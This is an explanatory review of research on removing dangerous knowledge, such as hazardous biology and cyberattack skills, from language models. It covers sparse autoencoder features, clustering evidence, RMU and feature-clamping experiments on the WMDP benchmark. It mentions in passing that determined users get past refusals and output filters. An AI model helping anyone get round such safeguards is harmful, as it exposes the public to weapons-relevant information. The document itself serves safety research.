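# Feature clustering and the targeted removal of dangerous capabilities from language models

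## What clustering and removal mean

Targeted capability removal is the attempt to remove one body of knowledge or skill from a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The usual targets are knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. Developers already train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, and some also filter the models' outputs, but determined users still get past both safeguards, as Shilov, Cloud and colleagues note in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Those users would get much less dangerous information from a model that lacked the knowledge.

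Removal is difficult because the same model should still help vaccine researchers and people who patch software. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) argues that in such dual-use fields, legitimate work and attacks share technical vocabulary and phrasing, so a model trained to predict the next word represents the two similarly, at least in its earlier layers. A careless edit then removes useful scientific knowledge along with the dangerous knowledge.

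Features that tend to be active on the same kind of text also tend to point in similar directions, so the features for biology, for example, form a rough cluster. An engineer might therefore be able to remove one cluster and leave the others intact. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) gives another reason to work with features, which is that an edit people can interpret would justify more confidence that the knowledge is gone and not just temporarily hidden.

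### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token, does arithmetic on these lists and passes on a new list for each token. These lists are the model's activations. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point, or an arrow from the origin, in an $n$-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the arithmetic. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same whatever text the model processes, whereas the activations depend on the text. Anyone who downloads the model gets its weights.

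A neuron, which is a single entry in an activation list, rarely stands for one thing. It may respond to several unrelated kinds of text, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for recognisable concepts or patterns. The further an activation reaches in a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is active. For example, Farrell and colleagues describe a feature in a small Gemma model from Google that is active on text about evolution, natural selection and mutation.

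The standard explanation for why a model represents concepts as directions, rather than giving each concept its own neuron, is that it has too few neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that for a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ on how much any two directions may overlap, the number that fit grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 n$. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. A simple example is five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. No two are perpendicular, so each interferes a little with the others, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

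*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists four assumptions that this picture requires. The first is that the model computes many features from its input. The second is that each feature has a one-dimensional direction $d_i$. The third is that features combine by addition, so that an activation has the form $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The fourth is that the strengths are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The last three assumptions make up the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists it among the core hypotheses of that research. The hypothesis may not hold everywhere, since in some known cases several learned directions seem to be parts of one multidimensional feature.

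### How a sparse autoencoder finds them

Nobody hands researchers the list of directions. They estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of He and colleagues, the SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

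Here $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $m$, with $m$ much larger than $n$. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one dictionary feature. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ form the encoder, which determines the features that are present; $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that turns negative values into zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ form the decoder, which adds the features together to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each feature's direction is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$.

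Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the sizes of all the feature strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. This penalty pushes the SAE to explain each activation with few features, whereas the reconstruction term alone would let it use every feature a little on every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this loss in early work on language models. A common variant, which He and colleagues use for their SAEs, replaces the sum with $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, the number of nonzero features. For one small model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with targets of 80 or 160 active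 at a time.

The loss has no term for meaning, so people label each feature after training by reading the texts on which it is most active. The dictionary also depends on the researcher's choices, such as its size, since a larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. SAE features are therefore an estimate of how a model divides up its concepts, and a model's "biology features" are always relative to a particular SAE.

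To say that two features are close, one needs a measure. The usual one is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of many dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to perpendicular: with 2,000 dimensions, their cosine similarity typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. Even a modest similarity can therefore be well above chance. A feature cluster is a group of features whose directions are closer to one another than chance would predict. That is a fact about angles. Whether the features are active on the same documents is a separate fact, which one can measure without looking at the directions at all, and the interest of clustering lies in the two going together.

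### Where knowledge sits

The neurons in an ordinary transformer have no spatial layout, unlike those in the brain, where neurons that do similar work often lie side by side. Renumbering the neurons within a layer and rearranging their connections to match would leave the model's outputs exactly the same. To get a brain-like map in a language model, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) had to build one in. In *TopoLM*, they gave each unit a place on a square grid and added a term to the training loss that rewards nearby units for being active together. In other language models, "spatial" can only refer to directions in activation space, and "near" means at a small angle.

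When someone says that researchers have found where a model stores its knowledge of virology, they may mean that certain features are active on virology and cluster together. Features cluster when they point in roughly the same direction.

Feature clustering could also be about parts of the network. Localization is the search for the parameters or units that hold a piece of knowledge. Units include neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. One method is to measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) take text from one field and compute how much a small change to each weight would change the prediction error. They square that number and average it over the texts to get a score for each weight. Weights with high scores matter for that field, but they may also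 matter for other fields.

The claim could also be about entanglement, the degree to which two fields of knowledge share the same structure inside a model. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines entanglement in the data, where the examples a model should keep are most exposed to damage if they correlate with what it should forget.

Even if the directions of a set of features cluster together, it takes separate evidence to show that the features depend on one part of the network. Many weights, across several layers, may write to a given direction and read from it, so the weights behind a tidy cluster could be scattered all over the model. The closer together the features of a field lie, the harder it also becomes to delete one without weakening the others. Suppose two features have cosine similarity $s$, and an engineer deletes everything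 in the activation that lies along one of them. The other then loses a share $s^2$ of its strength. At a similarity of 0.1 the loss is one per cent, which hardly matters, but at 0.5 it is a quarter.

### Taking knowledge out and counting the damage

Ablation means setting something to zero to see what the model loses. To ablate an SAE feature, the experimenter subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. To ablate a neuron or a whole module, the experimenter zeroes out part of the network itself.

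Unlearning is the broader task of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The term dates from 2015, and early work mostly concerned privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that dangerous capabilities pose a different problem, in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Deleting a person's records means undoing the effect of those particular examples, which they call untraining. For a dangerous capability, the available examples are only a sample of the relevant material, and the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on any of that material. Retraining from scratch without it would be the direct method, but that takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion, so most methods adjust the finished model.

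Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model contains no record to look up and delete. An edit can suppress knowledge, so that it stays in the weights but does not show, or remove it, so that it is no longer in the weights.

An unlearning experiment needs at least a forget set, which is text covering what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text covering what it should keep. Collateral damage is any loss of knowledge or skill the model was meant to keep, and how much of it an experimenter sees depends on what is in the retain set. If the forget set is hazardous virology and the retain set is general encyclopedia text, an edit that removes half of the model's knowledge of biology can still look precise. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues split the retained data into a remote set and an adjacent set, which contains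 text on benign subjects close to the target. Ataee and Triantafillou likewise test on text from the same field as the forget set as well as on unrelated text.

Most of the experiments on dangerous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are meant as proxies for hazardous knowledge, and their writers screened out sensitive information before release. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 per cent. Researchers usually measure collateral damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge whose subjects range from US history to virology and computer security. A model's average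 MMLU score can change little even when its accuracy collapses in one or two subjects.

The WMDP paper also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the fine-tuning method against which much later work compares itself. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert_2^2,$$

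where $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the edited model for token $t$, $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ weighs the two terms; $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the tokens of each set. On hazardous text, in other words, the method drives the activations towards a large meaningless vector, which later layers can do little with. On retained text it holds them where they were. Only three layers change. For the retain set the WMDP team chose general Wikipedia text over text on neighbouring subjects, so that the retain term would not teach the model again what the forget term was taking out.

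### The argument in six premises

Stated loosely, the argument is that dangerous biology can be removed cleanly because biology features lie together. With the missing steps filled in, it has six premises.

1. Features of one field lie close together. This is a claim about angles between directions, and it leaves open how fine the grouping is: a cluster for all of science is less use than a cluster for pathogens.
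2. Acting on those features disables the capability. A feature may be active whenever a subject comes up without being what the model relies on to answer questions about it.
3. Researchers can find the parameters that hold the knowledge. An edit to activations leaves the original knowledge in the weights, so lasting removal has to reach the weights too.
4. Benign knowledge does not share those parameters. Otherwise the edit takes vaccine research with it.
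5. Knowledge does not quickly return once an edit has taken it out. The test is relearning: train the edited model further and see how soon its old scores come back.
6. The capability depends on that knowledge and not on general skill. A model that can reason well, read papers or work out an answer from neighbouring facts may manage without the missing piece.

Clustering is direct evidence for only the first premise. It somewhat supports the idea that acting on a group of features could disable a capability, since a group is easier to target than thousands of scattered directions. It may even be evidence against the premise that benign knowledge lies elsewhere, because the features nearest to those for dangerous virology are likely the ones for ordinary virology.

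A developer who keeps the weights private needs fewer of the premises than one who releases them. If a company serves a model only through its own interface, it could rely on an edit to activations, because users cannot switch the edit off, and finding the right parameters then matters less. Farrell and colleagues suggest this use for their method. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove such an edit or train the model further, so the premises about parameters and relearning must hold.

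A developer who has not yet trained the model can also try to make some of the premises true in advance. Gradient routing trains a model so that examples from a chosen field update only a set-aside part of the network, which the developer can later delete. The developer knows the location because they chose it. Data filtering leaves the chosen material out of the training data, so the developer doesn't need a location. Both methods still depend on the premise about general skill. As Bogen and colleagues observe, generative models produce things that were never in their training data, so a model may still arrive at information it has not seen.

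## How strongly features cluster, and at what scale

On a two-dimensional map of an SAE's features, related features tend to appear near each other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, reports such neighbourhoods. But reducing thousands of dimensions to two can create groups that don't exist in the original space. To measure clustering rather than judge it by eye, Li and colleagues grouped features by when they are active, grouped them separately by direction, and checked whether the two groupings agreed.

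### Sorting features by when they are active

They used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and an SAE with about 16,000 features for the activations after layer 12, near the middle of the model. On average, 41 features were active on each token. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of code, scientific papers, web pages and other text, and counted a feature as active when its strength was above 1. Two features co-occurred if both were active anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A block is a few paragraphs at most, but that is long enough to link features that belong to one subject even when no single word activates both.

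Raw counts favour features that are active all the time, so the counts need a correction for chance. Out of $N$ blocks, let feature $i$ be active in $N_i$, feature $j$ in $N_j$, and both together in $N_{ij}$. The phi coefficient is then

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{N\,N_{ij} - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i\,(N - N_i)\,N_j\,(N - N_j)}}.$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks. By chance, both would be active in about 10 blocks, which gives a phi of zero. If they share 50 blocks, phi is 0.44. A cruder measure is the share of blocks in which the two features are both active or both inactive. It would be high in both cases, at 0.82 and 0.90, because most features are inactive in most blocks. Li and colleagues tried that measure and three others, and phi gave the best match with direction.

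Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which treats the features as points joined by links of different strengths and divides them into groups so that the strong links mostly fall within a group. The researcher chooses the number of groups. Li and colleagues called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain.

To compare the lobes with the features' directions, they clustered the same features again, using cosine similarity as the strength of each link, and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings. This is 0 when the groupings agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. The result was 954 standard deviations above the average for randomly shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier on 80 per cent of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. It scored 74 standard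 deviations higher than the same classifier given random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how tight the clusters are. The standard deviation of a chance result shrinks as the number of features grows, so with thousands of features even weak clustering produces a very large figure. For two equal groups of 8,000 features, an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06 would be more than 900 standard deviations above chance.

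Li and colleagues also found a link between activity and direction among individual features. Each feature had higher phi coefficients with its nearest neighbours in direction than with randomly chosen features, though the effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. They ran the lobe tests only on layer 12, where clustering may be easier to find, since they found that features spread out least evenly across directions in the middle layers.

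### What the lobes contain

To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents through the model and noted, for each block of text, which lobe had the largest share of its features active. With two lobes of about the same size, one was for code and mathematics and the other for English text. With three, the code and mathematics lobe remained and the English lobe mostly split in two. One part was most active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and the other on scientific papers.

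None of these lobes is as narrow as virology, let alone bioweapons. The three lobes average more than 5,000 of the 16,000 features each, and a lobe for scientific papers presumably covers oncology and soil science along with anything hazardous. Deleting that lobe would remove much of what makes the model useful to scientists. Dividing the features into more lobes would make each one smaller, but Li and colleagues claim a match between activity and direction only "at coarse enough scale".

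At the finest scale, "The Geometry of Concepts" looked for sets of four features in which the difference between one pair matches the difference between the other, as the step from Austria to Vienna might match the step from Switzerland to Bern. It initially found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, one of the strongest directions of difference between words tracked word length, and removing such directions made the pattern much clearer. Angles between directions can therefore reflect properties of the text that are unrelated to its subject.

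### Why related features end up close

Li and colleagues did not explain why the lobes form. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, offer an explanation from a small network whose true features they knew in advance. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network had to compress that record into far fewer dimensions and then recover it. If word $i$ has direction $w_i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is not, the network recovers the word from

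$$\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i,$$

with negative results set to zero. The left-hand term is the word's own signal, the sum is interference from the other words, and $b_i$ is a constant that the network learns. In the pentagon example, interference is pure noise, and the best arrangement keeps the directions as far apart as possible. But words in real text are correlated. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so if the two directions are similar, the presence of one word helps the network recover the other.

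When the network had 200 dimensions, the words formed distinct clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Large language models also have limited dimensions and often train with weight decay, so their features may cluster for the same reasons.

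If this explanation carries over, features lie close to each other when people write about their subjects together, whether or not those subjects are dangerous. This matters for the benign subjects next to a hazardous one. Clustering also varies from group to group, so an average over a whole dictionary is a poor guide to any one subject. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months of the year became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern.

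In some models, features are active together without their directions forming visible clusters. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines models trained on gene activity in single cells. Their SAE features formed modules that were active together, but a map of the features' directions showed no structure, and the average cosine similarity between features was 0.0007. The low average is only weak evidence against clustering, because most pairs of features in any dictionary are unrelated, but the map suggests that the match Li and colleagues found does not always occur.

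### Smaller clusters and larger dictionaries

Related features form groups much smaller than a lobe. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a single feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the next dictionary and eleven in the largest, which has 34 million features. A group of features for one family of pathogens is therefore quite conceivable.

However, how close such features are can depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates this with a toy case. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for pet, cat and dog, and each animal activates the pet direction as well as its own. An SAE with room for only two features learns a mixture of pet and cat and a mixture of pet and dog. If the mixtures are equal, the two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the pet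 component. An SAE with room for three features, trained on the same model, learns the original directions, which have a cosine similarity of zero.

Some evidence suggests that crowded regions of a dictionary are more than accidents of SAE training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, a very small open model, from three random starting points. For each feature, they calculated the average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the feature recurred in the other two runs. Features with closer neighbours recurred more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seemed to leave the SAE more freedom in how to place its directions. In a pair made up of one feature that recurred and one that did not, the recurring feature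 has the closer neighbours about 82 per cent of the time. Activation frequency distinguishes the two only 61 per cent of the time.

Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every training run has to represent. But the finding depends on the SAE's settings. When they allowed 64 active features per token, 64 per cent of the features recurred, but only about 3 per cent did when they allowed 256.

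### Clusters without a subject

Some features may lie close together because of a quirk of transformers. In many models, a few entries in the activation lists take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this caused a single direction to carry between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variation in the middle-layer activations of ten models. An SAE has to reproduce this direction, and it can do so in infinitely many ways, by adding up features that each lean partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. Each model's SAE had between 38 and 106 such features, about one per cent of those in use. They were almost entirely products of the random starting point of training, and at most 2.6 per cent recurred when Delisle and Tan trained the SAE again.

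Delisle and Tan studied how these features distort rankings of importance and did not test clusters. However, features that lean the same way along one direction are closer to one another than chance would predict. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 62 of them were active almost exclusively on the opening token, so they would also be active together in many documents. Such a group could look like a cluster by both direction and activity even though its features share no subject.

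This objection does little to weaken the evidence for the lobes. Gemma-2-2b was one of the two least affected models, and one per cent of a dictionary cannot account for groups of thousands of features. Lim and colleagues' result is also evidence against massive activations being the main source of crowding. They found that crowded features recur more than others, whereas the features Delisle and Tan describe rarely recur. Crowding was the best single predictor even in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that Delisle and Tan found badly affected.

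The objection is more serious for a small cluster in a model such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation. A cluster of fifty features there could easily be made up of the wrong ones. When ranking features, Delisle and Tan address this by leaving out every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removes less than 4 per cent of the features in use, and it would also work for clusters.

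### Close directions and different effects

Even a cluster with a real subject may not behave as a unit when removed. Ablating a feature always subtracts some multiple of the same direction, but later layers process what remains, and the outcome depends on the rest of the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They studied Gemma-2-2b after layer 12, where Li and colleagues found the lobes, using three other SAEs with about 65,000 features each. They ablated one feature at a time in many prompts and recorded how the model's scores for all next tokens changed each time. If a feature has one consistent effect, these changes all point the same way.

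Hoang and colleagues selected features that help the model recall which country a city is in, and had enough data to judge 10,632 of them across the three SAEs. Only 25 had a single consistent effect. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Features for operations on the prompt itself, such as copying an earlier word, were even less consistent, which makes sense because the word to be copied keeps changing.

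Hoang and colleagues did not compare neighbouring features, so applying their results to clusters is an inference. But if a feature seldom has the same effect across prompts, its direction is a poor predictor of its neighbours' effects.

Groups of features can still matter a great deal to what a model can do. Hoang and colleagues tested a model on matching words to labels given in the prompt. When they ablated nine features that were active on nearly all examples of the task, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When they ablated nine similarly active features chosen at random, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent. However, they had picked the first nine by how active they were, not by how close they were to each other.

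### Specialised neurons

Structure could also show up in the neurons themselves. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for it in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution to a task by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains.

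They then tested whether the neurons affect accuracy. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of the top neurons for another task with those neurons' activations from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Examples | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
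|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Grammar, word forms, word meanings | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Arithmetic, logic, code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Buoyancy, stability, temperature | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Emotions, beliefs, norms | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the lobes in one respect, since Han and colleagues intervened on the neurons and saw the damage stay mostly within a domain in all six models. But the four domains are as broad as the lobes, and they are kinds of thinking rather than subjects such as biology. Answering a question about a pathogen would require language, probably some reasoning, and facts that none of the 46 tasks was designed to isolate. The damage within a domain is also a concern for targeted removal, because arithmetic and code are quite different skills but share enough neurons for damage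 to spread between them. Two branches of biology might well share more.

The neurons for different domains do not occupy separate places either. Most of them lie in the same middle and late layers, although language also has many in the early ones. To get contiguous patches, researchers have to reward them in training, as Rathi and colleagues did with TopoLM. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, did this with an existing model that handles images, sound and text. Their version, Topo-Omni, gives every unit a position on one flat sheet and adds this term to the training loss:

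$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \text{corr}(r_{ij}, d_{ij})\bigr).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activity of units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is their nearness on the sheet, $1/(1 + \text{distance})$. The loss is small when units that are active together are close together.

After training on about 4,400 videos, Topo-Omni had patches for faces, scenes, speech and language, among other things. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top tenth of the face units in the part of the model that processes images, it almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but could still recognise most bodies, scenes and objects. The patches did not measurably reduce the model's overall ability. It scored 43.8 per cent on a test that combines images, sound and text, against 43.4 per cent for the original model. A version trained without the spatial term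 matched human brain responses about as well, so the term seems to affect where the specialised units are more than whether they exist. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that such units are scattered in ordinary networks, so there is no compact region to target.

### Hazardous biology and cyberattacks

A literature search found no published measurement of how tightly features cluster for hazardous biology or cyberattacks, the subjects that developers most want to remove. Researchers who work with these features group them by activity. *CRISP* (2025), which presents an unlearning method, sorts biosecurity features into those that stand out on harmful text, those that stand out on benign text and those that are frequent in both. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) ranks features by how strongly they are active on cybersecurity text. Features grouped in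 either way could still point in many different directions.

Two other findings come closer to measuring geometry. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes, each of which finds the direction that best separates text with one kind of harmful content, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons, from text without it. The 55 directions fitted into a space of surprisingly few dimensions, which suggests that a model represents different kinds of harmful content in a similar way. But racial hate and weapons have little factual knowledge in common, so the directions more likely share harmfulness in general than any technical subject. *RepSelect* (2026) analyses activations on the forget set directly. In the middle layers, the main directions along which those activations vary were 1.8 to 2.1 times more selective for the forget set than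 for other text. Some of the structure is therefore specific to the hazardous material, but these are directions of overall variation, not individual features, and they are still quite active on text about things the model should retain.

The missing measurement would not be hard to make. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports one for features that respond to informal language in several languages, comparing the average cosine similarity among those features with their similarity to 1,000 random features, in five separate draws. The informal-language features formed a denser group, especially in the deeper of the two layers. For dangerous virology, the useful comparison is with features for ordinary virology rather than random features, because almost any two biology features will be closer than chance.

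## Switching off biology features

If a model relies on its biology features to answer questions about pathogens, it should answer them worse when those features are off. Farrell and colleagues were the first to test this directly on hazardous knowledge. Setting a biology feature to zero changed almost nothing, but pushing it well below zero could make the model choose a wrong answer. Later methods have had much larger effects, though it is less clear that they work by removing something the model needs.

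### The questions and the side effects

Farrell and colleagues used two small chat models, Gemma-2b-it and its successor Gemma-2-2b-it, and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Gemma-2b-it answers 44 per cent of them correctly, but many of those answers are probably lucky guesses. To find the questions it could answer reliably, the researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model got right every time.

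This filter removes lucky guesses, but the model can still pass it by using test-taking tricks. The longest option is correct in 42 per cent of the questions. For 39 of the 172 questions, the model chose the right option in every ordering of the options even when the researchers left out the question itself. A correct answer to these questions is weak evidence that the model knows the biology.

One test for side effects was the model's accuracy on MMLU questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging, filtered in the same way. The other was how much worse the model became at predicting 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Neither test focuses on biology, so damage to the model's ordinary biology knowledge could go unnoticed.

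### Zero and below zero

Their most detailed example uses a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and the Gemma-2b-it feature for evolution, natural selection and mutation, at layer 9 of 18. The correct option was A. Wherever the feature was active, they set its strength to a fixed value, which they lowered in steps.

With the feature set to zero, the model still gave answer A a probability above 0.99, and this changed little down to −5. Between −10 and −15, probability began to move from A to C. By about −20, the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The values that worked were large compared with the feature's highest natural strength on the WMDP text, which was 10.88. Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not fall at any value down to −30.

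Fixing a feature's strength in this way is called clamping. If a feature has strength $f$ and direction $d$, zeroing it subtracts $f d$ from the activation, whereas clamping it to $-c$ subtracts $(f + c)\,d$. With $f = 5$ and $c = 20$, the clamp subtracts five times as much. Zeroing tests whether the model needs the feature, but a negative clamp tests only whether a strong push in the opposite direction can change the answer, which is a much easier test to pass.

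The model also became almost certain of a wrong option, which doesn't look like ignorance. A model that had lost the knowledge should guess, and would then be right in about six of the 24 orders of the answer options. The clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders, and for other features and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues could not tell whether such an edit destroys information or replaces it with other information.

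The researchers concluded that zeroing is ineffective, but they present a detailed result for only one feature and one question. All their tests with groups of features used negative clamps. Clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b-it could lower WMDP accuracy about as much as RMU, the fine-tuning method they used for comparison. The clamps did more damage than RMU to performance on unrelated MMLU subjects, though apparently less to the prediction of web text. The researchers judged that either SAEs or the methods for intervening on them would have to change a great deal before the approach could compete.

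### When to push and which way

The SAE determines both when a clamp is applied and which direction it pushes the model's activations. To separate the two, Farrell and colleagues kept the timing but changed the direction. Whenever a chosen biology feature was active, they clamped a randomly selected feature instead.

In Gemma-2-2b-it, random directions removed much less knowledge than the biology directions and did more damage to web text, so the choice of direction mattered. In Gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well. The biology features in that model may have served only to detect the subject, with any large change to the activations at that point being enough to spoil the answer. The experiments also differed in the layer, the SAE and the method of choosing features, so it is unclear why the results differed.

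A later experiment strengthens the case for detection. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) worked with the base version of Gemma-2-2b. In one version of their method, whenever any of ten biology features was active, they clamped a single other feature, whose label linked it to refusing requests and which had no obvious connection to biology. WMDP biology accuracy fell from 58.6 to 27.2 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent when they clamped five biology features directly. Accuracy on the four MMLU subjects they tested also fell, from 57.1 to 53.5 per cent. RMU reduced WMDP accuracy less, to 31.5 per cent, but caused no loss on the MMLU subjects.

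A lower score after clamping is therefore poor evidence that a model relied on the clamped features, since it may show only that they were active at the right time.

### Groups chosen by activity

The trial also provides little evidence about clusters in the geometric sense. To choose features for Gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues counted how often each one was active on hazardous biology papers and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features that were active on more than a set share (such as 1 per cent) of the Wikipedia tokens and, from the rest, chose those most often active on the biology papers. For Gemma-2b-it, they got slightly better results by estimating how much each feature contributed to the correct answers and then dropping features that harmed MMLU accuracy.

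Neither procedure uses the angles between features, so the ten features in a group could point in unrelated directions. Li and colleagues' lobes are far larger than these groups, and nobody checked the angles within the groups. The trial tests whether features that are active on the same material can be used to control a capability. If they can, an engineer can select them by their activity alone.

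### A fixed limit on damage

Almost any method can remove more knowledge if the experimenter accepts more damage, which makes methods hard to compare. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) therefore set a limit on the damage in advance. For each SAE, they ran 16 versions of the clamping method, with different numbers of features, clamp strengths and cut-offs for activity on Wikipedia text. They kept only the versions that scored above 0.99 accuracy on MMLU questions the original model always got right. The SAE's unlearning score came from the lowest WMDP biology accuracy among these versions.

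The rule stops a method from scoring well by ruining the model. However, choosing the best of 16 versions by their results on the test questions inflates the score somewhat. The MMLU questions also come from the same four subjects that Farrell and colleagues used, so the score still doesn't reflect damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

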